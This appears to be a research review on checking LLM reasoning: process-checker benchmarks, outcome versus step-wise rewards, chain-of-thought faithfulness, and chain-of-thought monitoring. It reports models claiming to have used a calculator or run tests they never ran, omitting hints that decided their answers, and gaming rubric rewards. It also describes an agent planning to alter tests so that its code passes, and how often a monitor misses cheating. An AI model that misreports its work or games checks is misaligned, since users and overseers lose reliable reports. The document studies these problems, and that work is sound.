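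The table shows how often each checker correctly named the first wrong step or said there was none. Each verdict is the checker's most common one across eight attempts.

| Checker | ProcessBench, blind | ProcessBench, with answer | OPV-Bench, blind | OPV-Bench, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 84.7% | 83.3% | 57.9% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 83.2% | 82.2% | 56.9% | 67.0% |
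| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 84.4% | 83.2% | 61.0% | 66.4% |
| OPV | 80.9% | 80.1% | 71.9% | 78.9% |

The reference answer helped only on OPV-Bench. These checkers can probably solve most ProcessBench problems themselves, in which case the answer gives them little new information. The table doesn't separate solutions by whether the final answer is correct, so the gains on OPV-Bench could come mainly from solutions with wrong answers, as they did in the physics experiment.

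Wu and colleagues also ran OPV on about 674,000 mathematical solutions from a training dataset that had been filtered only by final answer. OPV flagged 53,700 in at least six of eight attempts. Experts reviewed 50 of these and upheld the flag in 44, including one that was not a mathematics problem. In 19 of the 50, the solution had changed the problem or added a false condition. Wu and colleagues estimate from these results that at least 7% of the solutions contain process errors.

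So a checker can flag errors behind correct answers with few false alarms if it reports only the cases it flags consistently. The review doesn't show how many errors OPV missed, because nobody checked a sample of the solutions it passed. OPV also checks a summary of the reasoning that leaves out abandoned attempts and mistakes the model overturned, so the summary would omit many of the repaired errors that the physics checkers had to find.

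*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 checkers on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for recent olympiad problems. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, such as requests for a proof. A flawed proof normally ends with the statement it was meant to prove, so its conclusion doesn't show that the argument failed.

As a checker, GPT-5's balanced accuracy was 0.897 when judging whether a whole solution was sound, but 0.706 when it had to identify the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.857 to 0.525. Weaker checkers mostly accepted nearly every step. The 72-billion-parameter process reward model in the earlier table had an F1 score of 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 here. Part of the difference may come from stricter marking, because Pandit and colleagues also count a step as wrong if it is inadequately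 supported.

Some newer results provide little evidence about whether checkers catch errors behind correct answers. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly identified the erroneous step in 80.7% of flawed GSM8K solutions from ProcessBench. The paper's method for tracing an error to its origin left that figure unchanged but raised accuracy on error-free solutions from 79.3% to 95.3%. Only 7 of the 207 flawed solutions have a correct answer, so a checker could miss all seven with almost no effect on its score.

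### Designing a better test

Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing checkers without the reference answer, reporting results separately for solutions with correct and wrong answers, and scoring whether a checker locates the error as well as whether it detects one. Separate results matter even when the reference answer is hidden, because a strong checker can solve the problem itself and compare its answer with the solution's.

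*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark in mathematics and engineering, has checkers give separate verdicts on the process and the result, so a correct result doesn't automatically earn the process a pass. But the prompt includes the reference answer, so a checker can still trust the steps because the result matches it.

Tests also need many more errors behind correct answers. Halving the width of the interval for the physics checkers would take about 96 such errors instead of 24. At the rate in that dataset, researchers would have to label about 950 solutions to find them. It would take less work to plant errors in correct solutions without changing the answer, as *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) does for questions about images. Planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones, though, as Mukherjee and colleagues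 found with GPT-4o.

Scores for locating the first wrong step need a baseline, because the first error is more likely at some positions than at others. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), two small checkers located that step in 32% and 33% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions. A method that used only the step's position could reach 22.5%.

A checker can also identify the faulty step for the wrong reason. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a checker that found the faulty step in a handshake problem but "corrected" the answer to 22 instead of 12. The paper therefore also requires a correction that leads to a valid solution. When the original answer was already correct, a correct final answer doesn't show that the correction fixed the error, so someone has to read the corrected reasoning.

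Judging checkers by the answers they select can favour the wrong checker. Zhang and colleagues had process reward models choose among eight solutions to each problem. A model trained on labels from continuations chose a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for one trained on human labels. But on ProcessBench, the model trained on human labels had an F1 score of 56.5, compared with 40.1 for the other model. A process reward model that correctly rejects a solution for flawed reasoning loses a point in the selection test if that solution is the only one with a correct answer.

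## What does rewarding only final answers do to the steps?

Training that rewards only correct final answers reinforces every step in a solution that reaches the right answer, including any false ones. It also favours sound reasoning, which reaches the right answer more often. Which effect is stronger depends on the task, the model, and what researchers compare the trained model with.

### The same credit for every step

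Many developers train reasoning models with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to one problem. A program gives each solution a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. The solution's advantage is

A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes every token in a solution more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

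Suppose a model writes eight solutions and four have the right answer. Then μ and σ are both 0.5, so A is +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If the min() trace is one of the four with the right answer, the false 26,047 gets the same +1 as the correct steps around it.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each step in 1,000 of Qwen3-8B's solutions to mathematics problems, written with its reasoning mode switched off. The 388 solutions with right answers contained 1,928 steps, of which 350 (18.2%) were wrong. Half of those solutions had at least one wrong step. In the solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of steps were correct, and an outcome reward would penalise all of those correct steps.

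The judge was instructed to assume earlier steps were correct, so it may have passed many steps that only carried an earlier mistake forward. The counts also come from a model that had not yet been through this training. They show which steps would receive the wrong credit, but not whether false steps become more common as a result.

### Why sound reasoning can still win

An outcome reward cannot separate true steps from false ones within a single solution. Over many solutions it partly can, because those with false steps fail more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. Let p be the chance that the model reasons soundly, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group, the average advantages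 are:

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so training should make sound reasoning more likely.

In the earlier example of a hard set of questions, p = 0.2, α = 1 and β = 0.25, so 40% of answers are correct and σ is about 0.49. Sound solutions have an advantage of +1.22. The quarter of unsound solutions that reach the right answer also get +1.22, while the rest get −0.82, so unsound solutions average −0.31.

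The theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one group, but a particular shortcut can give the right answer more often than the group average. In this example, training encourages any shortcut that gives the right answer more than 40% of the time. That threshold rises as the model improves, so training eventually discourages a shortcut that works 60% of the time, but never one that always works, such as remembering the answer. The reward also doesn't discourage errors that leave the answer unchanged, like the one in the min() trace.

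Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail. A model may have learned false beliefs that appear in chains with correct answers, and training could then reinforce them.

### The first comparison

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first comprehensive comparison, on a language task, of training with feedback on reasoning steps and training with feedback on final answers. They used a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model and grade-school problems from GSM8K.

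For the outcome version, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers trained it on those with the right answer, then repeated this cycle. For the process version, they trained the model on solutions written by people. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions, and the researchers selected one by majority vote on the answer or with the help of a reward model. Human raters then checked the steps in 200 solutions with correct answers from each setup.

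| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Correct answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

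The lower figure in each range includes only errors that both raters marked, and the upper figure includes errors that either marked. The ranges are wide and overlap, but the pattern is the same with both selection methods. The models gave similar numbers of wrong answers, but the one trained on final answers made more errors in the steps leading to correct ones. In one solution, that model correctly found that a man uses six face masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two, which gave the right total for two days.

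The first two rows don't isolate the effect of the reward, because only one of the models had learned from human solutions. When that model was also trained on final answers, its rate of reasoning errors rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not a significant difference. So the outcome reward may have done little harm here, and the larger difference between the first two rows could come from learning from the human solutions.

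The outcome reward model was trained only on labels for final answers, but its scores agreed more often with human labels for the steps (85% of the time) than with labels for final answers (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a good step than to work out the answer. When they rewarded the language model using these scores instead of the correctness of its answers, the error rate fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics problems of this kind, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer.

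### Reasoning before and after outcome training

Researchers have since disagreed about whether outcome training improves a model's reasoning at all. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, models without this training could solve as many problems as models with it. They suggested that the training only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

Wen and colleagues reply that pass@K, the measure behind this finding, includes lucky answers. They propose CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and a sound chain of thought. Suppose a model writes n solutions, of which c have the right answer and d have both the right answer and sound reasoning. The estimates are

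pass@K = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − d, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K things from n. With eight solutions, four right answers, two of them sound, and K = 2, there are 28 possible pairs. Six of these contain no right answer, so pass@2 is 1 − 6/28, or 0.79. Fifteen contain no solution that is both right and sound, so CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 15/28, or 0.46.

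The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained by rewarding correct final answers to about 17,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the original model's pass@K caught up with the trained model's as the number of attempts grew, but its CoT-Pass@K remained well below, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which was held after the cutoff for Qwen2.5-32B's training data, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

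The benefit was smaller on easier mathematics problems and absent on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics questions. In a separate test, Wen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Outcome training improved its first attempts at mathematics problems but gave no clear gain on CoT-Pass@K with many attempts.

They also repeated the training of Qwen2.5-32B and tracked the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. This share rose from early in training, but on questions the model learned to answer correctly almost every time, the median was still only about 0.7 after 400 training steps. Once all the answers in a group are right, every solution gets the same reward and the model has nothing left to learn from, so the remaining flaws in its reasoning stay.

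### How far to trust the judge

These results depend on the judgments of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model that checked each chain three times. Wen and colleagues report results for chains that passed at least once, at least twice and all three times. If the model wrongly passes a flawed chain 10% of the time and its mistakes are independent, requiring three passes cuts that rate to 0.1%. The mistakes may not be independent, since an error that the model misses once could be one it tends to miss.

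The researchers also read some of the chains themselves, mainly where a model got a few answers right but the judge rejected all the reasoning. In one case, Qwen2.5-32B treated a rhombus as a square and gave its centre the wrong coordinates, but still reached the correct answer, 480. The judge caught both errors.

Checks like this guard against wrongly rejecting the original model's solutions, but they provide less evidence about errors the judge missed in the trained model's solutions. Wen and colleagues note that their results could also mean the model increasingly learned to write chains in which this judge finds no error.

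In an experiment that relies less on the judge, they trained fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B on chains from different stages of outcome training. Chains from later stages generally produced more accurate models, and a copy trained on the finished model's chains came close to that model's accuracy. This held even for chains in which the judge had found an error. But the experiment measures how useful the chains are for training, not whether their steps are true. Chandra and colleagues' models, for example, also learned from chains with wrong answers.

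### Rewarding solutions with a marking scheme

Mang and colleagues tried to use training to remove the reasoning flaws that remain when a model is trained with an outcome reward. They first sorted the flaws behind their outcome-trained model's correct answers into six types.

| Kind of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without ruling out x = 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, but the question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 either way | 22 |
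| Rule from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| Miracle Step | Solves an equation to get x = −827, then writes the correct x = 73 on the next line | 21 |
| Unproven assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to give the largest area | 18 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Rounds too early, but the question asks for only one decimal place | 15 |

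Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. Each rubric had to work for any valid method, and might give points for checking a condition or for linking a result to the steps before it. Gemini used the rubrics to score sample solutions, and a small model learned to predict those scores. Mang and colleagues used the small model's predictions as the reward for a second copy of Qwen3-4B and kept the other training settings unchanged.

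The table shows how many AIME 2024 problems each copy solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, before and after the researchers excluded flawed solutions.

| Reward | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 57.9% | 26.7% |
| Marking scheme | 83.9% | 62.6% |

Excluding flawed solutions removes more than half of the first copy's successes and about a quarter of the second's.

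The mix of flaws also changed. Miracle Steps fell from 175 to 50 and unchecked conditions from 232 to 113, while errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. Mang and colleagues attribute the rise to longer solutions, which give more chances for small errors.

In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by two and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The outcome-trained model mistook each single move for a whole round, so it reversed two rounds instead of six. It got the right answer because any two rounds cancel out, but its solution did not justify that answer. The other model justified its answer by proving that two rounds cancel, then made an arithmetic slip while checking it.

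Gemini wrote the marking schemes and also judged the final results, so the researchers compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 859 solutions. Gemini was too strict more often than too lenient. It rejected 93 of the 555 solutions that the experts considered sound and passed 9 of the 304 that they considered flawed.

The same check is a reason for some caution about the size of the improvement. The experts found flaws in 38% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 33% of the other model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was meant to test Gemini and may not represent either model well. Still, there is stronger evidence that the new reward lets the model solve more problems soundly than that any one of its correct answers is much safer to trust. The reward was also imperfect, since 17.6% of the solutions that the small scoring model gave full marks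 were false positives.

### A separate reward for each step

A marking scheme can recognise a false step, but if it produces a single score, training still applies that score to every token. Xie and colleagues' alternative gives each step its own reward:

1. GPT-5 writes several solutions to a problem. A program sorts them by final answer, and GPT-5 compares the two groups to list steps that a solution should contain, common errors, and useful optional ideas.
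2. The model in training writes eight solutions in numbered steps. Another language model decides which items on the list apply to each solution, and to which step.
3. Each step gains points for expected steps and useful ideas and loses points for common errors.
4. A program compares the step's points with those of the same-numbered step in the other solutions, using the GRPO formula. It adds the result to the solution's outcome advantage, but only for the tokens in that step.

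Suppose two of four solutions have the right answer, so their outcome advantages are +1 and those of the other two are −1. In three of the solutions, the second step earns 0.2 points. In the fourth, which has a right answer, the second step contains a listed error and scores −1. The four step scores have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.52, so the faulty step's advantage is −1.73. Adding the +1 for the right answer gives −0.73, so training now discourages the false step even though the answer was correct.

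Comparing steps by number is crude, because the second step of one solution may serve a different purpose from the second step of another. The method also depends on what GPT-5 puts on the list, so it would penalise 26,047 only if the list mentioned that calculation in some way.

The method improved accuracy, but rewarding final answers alone produced most of the gain. Across six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.4% before this training and 67.3% after training with DAPO, an outcome-only variant of GRPO. It reached 69.0% with a single rubric score per solution and 72.5% with step-wise rewards. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-32B were 54.6%, 72.3%, 73.1% and 75.8%.

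The 8-billion-parameter model trained with a single rubric score also used about 25 self-correcting phrases per solution on AIME 2025, and 48% of its solutions contained reasoning loops. Xie and colleagues think it learned to earn points by appearing to check its work. With step-wise rewards, the figures fell to about 15 phrases and 27%.

There is much less evidence that step-wise rewards make the steps sounder. It comes from one solution to each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The model trained on a single rubric score got 12 right, 10 of them with no wrong step. One of its solutions was unreadable, so its rate of fully correct solutions was 10 out of 29 (34.5%). The model trained with step-wise rewards got 14 out of 30 right (46.7%), all with no wrong step.

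Fourteen clean solutions are too few to show that errors have disappeared. If 15% of a model's correct answers had a wrong step, it would still produce 14 clean ones in a row about 10% of the time. The untrained model's four correct answers were also clean. The comparison also doesn't include a model rewarded only for final answers, so it doesn't show what that reward alone does to the steps.

The judge used in training was reasonably reliable. Two of the researchers agreed with it on 89% of decisions about whether an item applied and 81% of decisions about which step it belonged to.

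### Rewarding proofs

A proof problem has no final answer to compare with a reference, so the reward has to come from assessing the argument.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that can both write and check proofs. Its developers trained a language model to verify proofs, then used this verifier to improve the model that writes them. The training encourages the writer to find and fix problems in its own proof before submitting the final version. As the writer improves, its proofs become harder to check, so the developers use more computation to check them and train a better verifier on the results, without human labels.

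A verifier can also report faults that do not exist, which would penalise sound proofs. To reduce these errors, the developers added "meta-verification", which checks whether the reported faults are real.

Under this approach, a correct answer alone no longer earns the reward, but the writer can still be rewarded for steps with faults that the verifier regularly misses. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results on competition mathematics, which are good evidence of ability, but it also states that significant challenges remain.

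### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies compare. Wen et al. compare a model with itself before outcome training and find better reasoning. Uesato et al. and Mang et al. compare outcome training with methods that guide the steps, and find that outcome training leaves more flaws. Outcome training could well improve the steps, but by less than direct guidance would.

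The task determines how well the reward separates sound reasoning from unsound reasoning. If unsound reasoning almost never gives the right answer, α is much larger than β and the reward favours sound steps. If the answer is easy to guess, or many errors are harmless, α and β are close. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models could find paths after invalid traces, and outcome training made one of them more accurate but its traces less valid. Uesato and colleagues expect final answers to be a better guide to the steps in mathematics than in most other areas, where, for example, an assistant trained on user satisfaction might earn high ratings through manipulation.

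The starting model matters because one that already reasons well has less to gain, which may be why the 7-billion-parameter model improved so little with many attempts. The stage of training matters because the reward can discourage bad reasoning only while some of it still leads to wrong answers. A model can therefore improve greatly and still finish training with flaws in about 30% of its correct solutions to the questions it has mastered.

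Finally, the studies count different flaws. Mang and colleagues count an unchecked condition as a flaw, whereas Uesato and colleagues asked raters to look for major mistakes, which they defined as incorrect information or a step that the model would have to undo to reach the solution. A fair test would train copies of one model with each kind of reward. Experts would then mark randomly chosen correct solutions from each copy and from the original model, without knowing which model wrote them. Uesato and colleagues came closest, but their raters did not mark any solutions from before the training.

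## Can a reasoning chain serve as a verifiable record?

A reader can check whether the argument in a reasoning chain is sound. Checking whether the chain describes how the model reached its answer is much harder, and usually impossible outside a laboratory. For that purpose, a log kept by other software is better evidence than anything the model writes about itself.

### Truth, sufficiency and faithfulness

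People who keep a reasoning chain as a record may want its statements to be true and sufficient, meaning that the conclusion follows from them. They may also want the chain to be faithful to what the model did. A chain is valid if its statements are both true and sufficient.

| Property | How to check it | A correct answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Redo the calculations, look up the facts, reread the question | The min() trace, which gives 26,047 instead of 25,913 |
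| Sufficiency | Ask whether each claim follows from its premises | A model tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares that n² + n is always even |
| Faithfulness | Change the question, a step or the activations, and see whether the answer changes as the chain implies | A model remembers the answer and writes a derivation to go with it |

Every example in the last column ends in a correct answer, so a correct answer doesn't establish any of these properties.

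A valid chain justifies its answer whether or not the model used those steps, but faithfulness matters when someone wants to draw conclusions about the model's other answers. In *Correct but Incomplete*, Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie compare this to an exam, where an examiner reads a few worked solutions and infers that the student can solve similar problems. That inference works only if the student used the steps on the page. A perfect solution copied from a neighbour still proves the answer, but it gives the examiner no evidence of how the student would do on the next problem.

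### A cause that the chain leaves out

Richards and colleagues tested whether models mention a fact that changed their answer. They used 450 questions, split equally between school science, grade-school arithmetic and yes/no questions about facts. Six open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered each question twice, writing out their reasoning both times. The second time, the prompt also contained the correct answer, presented as a user's guess.

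The researchers then collected 30 cases per model in which the guess turned a wrong answer into a right one. According to their published rates, only 7 of these 180 chains mentioned the guess. Of the 173 that didn't, 87 gave a logically valid derivation of the answer. Someone who checked those 87 for truth and sufficiency would find nothing wrong with them, even though they omit the guess that apparently corrected the answer.

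The guess may not explain every case. Without it, all six models scored below 44% on the yes/no questions, where chance would give about 50%. Some of the answers counted as wrong may therefore have been unusable responses, and the longer prompt may have fixed that without the model copying the guess. The experiment also had no control that added an irrelevant sentence to the prompt. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, so some of the 87 derivations may have produced the answers that follow them.

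The lead author alone classified all the chains. Richards and colleagues claim only that valid chains can leave out a decisive fact. They don't estimate how often this happens on ordinary questions, and they argue that no current method can measure it.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides a clearer case. It describes research on Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced how features inside the model combine to produce its output, an approach similar to the attribution graphs in Zhao and colleagues' work.

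When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once, one to estimate the sum and one to work out its last digit. Since 6 plus 9 ends in 5, an estimate in the nineties is enough to settle on 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

That description is true of the sum and sufficient to prove it, but the model didn't calculate the sum that way. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned how to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of calculating them.

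Claude gave this description after the answer, so the example is good evidence that a model can misdescribe its own method, but weaker evidence about reasoning chains that come before an answer. If Claude had written out the carrying first, those digits would have been part of its input, and it might have used them.

The same research includes two such chains. In one problem, Claude needed the square root of 0.64, and its chain was faithful. The researchers found features for the square root of 64 active inside the model. In the other, Claude needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not easily calculate. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the researchers found no sign of the calculation inside the model.

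Claude also sometimes worked backwards when the question included a hint about the answer. Suppose the last step of a problem multiplies some number by 5, and the hint puts the answer at 4. A model can make its working match the hint by writing 0.8 for that number, whatever its true value is.

This kind of research can't yet serve as a routine audit. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so finding no sign of a calculation doesn't prove that none took place. Understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words also takes a few hours of human work, and a reasoning chain can be thousands of words long.

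### Claims to have done something

The software that connects a model to its tools can log whether the model used a calculator, ran a test or opened a web page, so people can know that the claim about the calculator was false without looking inside the model.

A false claim about an intermediate step is easy to overlook when the result is good. If a model writes that it ran 40 tests on a program and that all of them passed, the program may well work. But if the model never ran the tests, the user wrongly believes that they ruled out 40 kinds of failure. Checking the program's output on one example wouldn't reveal that the model skipped the tests.

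### Summaries in place of chains

Users of the leading commercial models usually can't even read the raw chain, because the companies show them a summary instead. People sometimes confuse the two. For example, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the company had "released the chain of thought" behind its solution to the unit distance problem, when it had released the rewritten summary.

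A summary of a reasoning chain can be an unreliable record because the raw chain may not reflect the model's computation, or the summary may not reflect the raw chain. Suppose a model incorrectly writes 26,047 for the first value in the min() puzzle, and the summary reads, "The first value is far above −69, so the minimum is −69." Everything in the summary is true, but it omits the false step. A summary could also add a justification that the chain lacked or introduce a new error. A sound summary is still a sound argument for the answer, but it is poor evidence that the original chain was sound.

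The companies also charge for the hidden tokens, as Kambhampati and colleagues point out, so customers pay for text that they cannot inspect.

DeepSeek publishes the raw chains of its R1 model. An earlier version, R1-Zero, tended to mix English and Chinese in its chains, so DeepSeek gave R1 extra training to reduce this. That training made the chains easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful.

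Raw chains are still hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed people one of four kinds of text: R1's raw chains, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, or correct chains generated by an algorithm. People found the summaries and explanations easier to interpret than the raw chains. Readers who want clarity therefore have a reason to prefer versions further from the model's own text.

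### How people respond to a visible chain

Many people will use a chain to decide whether to believe an answer they can't check. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high-school graduates and gave each one eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers. Half the answers were right. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

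The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, which differed in what accompanied the answer.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full chain | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

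In Palod and colleagues' table, seeing the full reasoning chain raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. These results don't support the study's conclusion that reasoning chains persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. They also don't support Kambhampati and colleagues, who cite the study as evidence that people accept more wrong answers when they see a chain or a summary.

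Each figure in the table comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Every difference in the wrong-answer column is smaller than that. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted wrong answers less often, which is promising but needs a larger study. The clearest result may be that people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

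Participants also rated whether the chain helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. When they found it helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. When they didn't, they accepted 36% of the answers, and 67% of their judgements were correct. A chain that seems clear may make people less careful. But participants rated the chain after judging the answer, so they may also have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

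Palod and colleagues asked only about answers, while *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice errors in the reasoning itself. Each of 800 participants saw a picture and a description of a social situation, a model's verdict on whether the situation was morally acceptable, and the chain of reasoning behind the verdict. The researchers had planted an error in some of the chains.

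| Planted error | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Missing steps were also the most common fault the researchers found in the chains that six models wrote without planted errors. Some of those steps may have been too obvious to mention.

People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who had read a reasoning chain without errors. Trust was also closely correlated with agreement with the verdict, and participants who agreed were somewhat less likely to report an error. The data don't show whether agreement affected error detection or the reverse. Someone might skim the reasoning because the verdict seems right, or reject the verdict after finding an error.

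People were also less likely to report an error when the chain used phrases such as "without doubt" (40.5%) than when its wording was neutral (47.0%). Their trust in the system hardly changed.

The study can't measure how well people catch errors behind correct answers, because moral questions have no reference answer that everyone accepts. But agreeing with a verdict probably has a similar effect on readers to knowing that an answer is right, since both remove a reason to look closely. Park and colleagues also asked participants directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Few people ask themselves that about every chain they read, so detection rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

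Visible reasoning seems to do less harm when readers can check the answer for themselves, though that is also when they least need a record. In *ReTrace* (2025), a study of ways to display reasoning traces, people who read raw traces for easy questions correctly judged whether the answer was right in 17 of 18 cases. Some became more doubtful when they saw the model repeatedly check itself.

### The dispute over traces as evidence

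Kambhampati and colleagues object to using intermediate tokens to judge an answer. They accept that some passages may be meaningful, but think this may be an accident, because the training data contain a lot of people's written reasoning and a model can reproduce its style. They expect the resemblance to human reasoning to fade as developers train models more heavily on final answers. Where trust matters, they want users or independent programs to verify the solution itself.

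Other researchers think traces are worth reading despite their imperfections. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), 41 researchers led by Tomek Korbak call traces a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They want developers to keep them readable enough for people and programs to monitor for signs of bad behaviour. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a connection so fragile that it needs protecting is a poor basis for safety, and that the ability to monitor models this way may be an illusion.

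The two sides have different uses in mind. A chain has to be complete to certify an answer, because a missing part could contain a decisive fact, but an incomplete chain can still serve as a warning. For example, an agent's statement that it plans to alter the test so that its program passes is a good reason to investigate, even if many other chains leave such plans out.

How much cheating a monitor can catch depends on how often the reasoning chain omits it, as a made-up example shows. Suppose an agent cheats on 500 of 10,000 tasks and mentions it in 60% of those cases. A monitor catches every mention, but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 9,500 honest chains. That makes 300 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so 76% of its alarms are correct. The monitor is useful, but it misses the other 200 cases of cheating, so the absence of an alarm doesn't mean that the agent was honest.

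Now suppose the agent mentions cheating about 4% of the time, the rate at which Richards and colleagues' models mentioned the user's guess. The monitor catches 20 cases and misses 480. With the same 95 false alarms, only 17% of its alarms are correct.

It isn't clear which of these is closer to reality. Copying an answer from the prompt takes almost no computation, so the model has little need to write anything about it. But a long plan may require more sequential steps than the model can carry out without writing (its opaque serial depth), and then it has to do some of the work in the text. So a model leaving out a one-word hint is weak evidence that it could also leave out a complicated scheme.

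Monitoring a model's reasoning chain has limits. Even when a model has to work through its text, that text need not be in plain English, and some researchers are experimenting with models that pass raw vectors from one step to the next instead of words. Kambhampati and colleagues welcome this because it lets developers optimise the intermediate tokens for accuracy alone, but a monitor would then have no text to read. Some bad behaviour also needs no long plan, since an agent can delete a file or copy a password in one short step.

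Their advice to verify solutions is sound when someone can do so. A program can check a path through a maze move by move, and the trace adds nothing to that check. The advice is harder to follow for the violin mute question, where the answer was just "down". A reader who doesn't know the answer needs an argument for it, but the argument only has to be true and sufficient, and the reader can check that without knowing whether the model used it. Kambhampati and colleagues criticize raw intermediate tokens, which they distinguish from explanations meant to teach or convince.

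### When harmless errors matter

An error that doesn't change the answer may still matter, depending on what the record is for. For a monitor that looks for signs of cheating, it makes no difference whether the model writes 26,047 or 25,913. But the error does matter if an engineer uses that number in another calculation. It also matters to someone who reads the chain to test the model's ability, because the next puzzle may depend on the exact number instead of a comparison with −69.

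A good proof should leave out errors that the model repaired or abandoned, but an audit record of what the model wrote should keep them. In the triangle example, the model got the height wrong and then found the area by another method. The record should include the wrong height because a developer might want to know how often the model makes that mistake.

This also makes "fewer errors in the trace" a doubtful goal for someone who wants faithful records. A developer could reach it by training the model to reason better or by editing the dead ends out of what users see. A reader who sees only the displayed trace can't tell which happened.

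### Records that outsiders can check

Some records are checkable without any assumption about what happened inside the model.

| Record | What an outsider can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Written proof | Whether the argument holds, if an expert reads it | How the model found it |
| Lean proof | That the formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim |
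| Code and its inputs | That the program gives the stated output | Whether the program answers the question |
| Tool log | What the system did and what came back | Why the model did it, and whether it used the result |
| Cited source | Whether the source exists and supports the claim | Whether the model relied on it |

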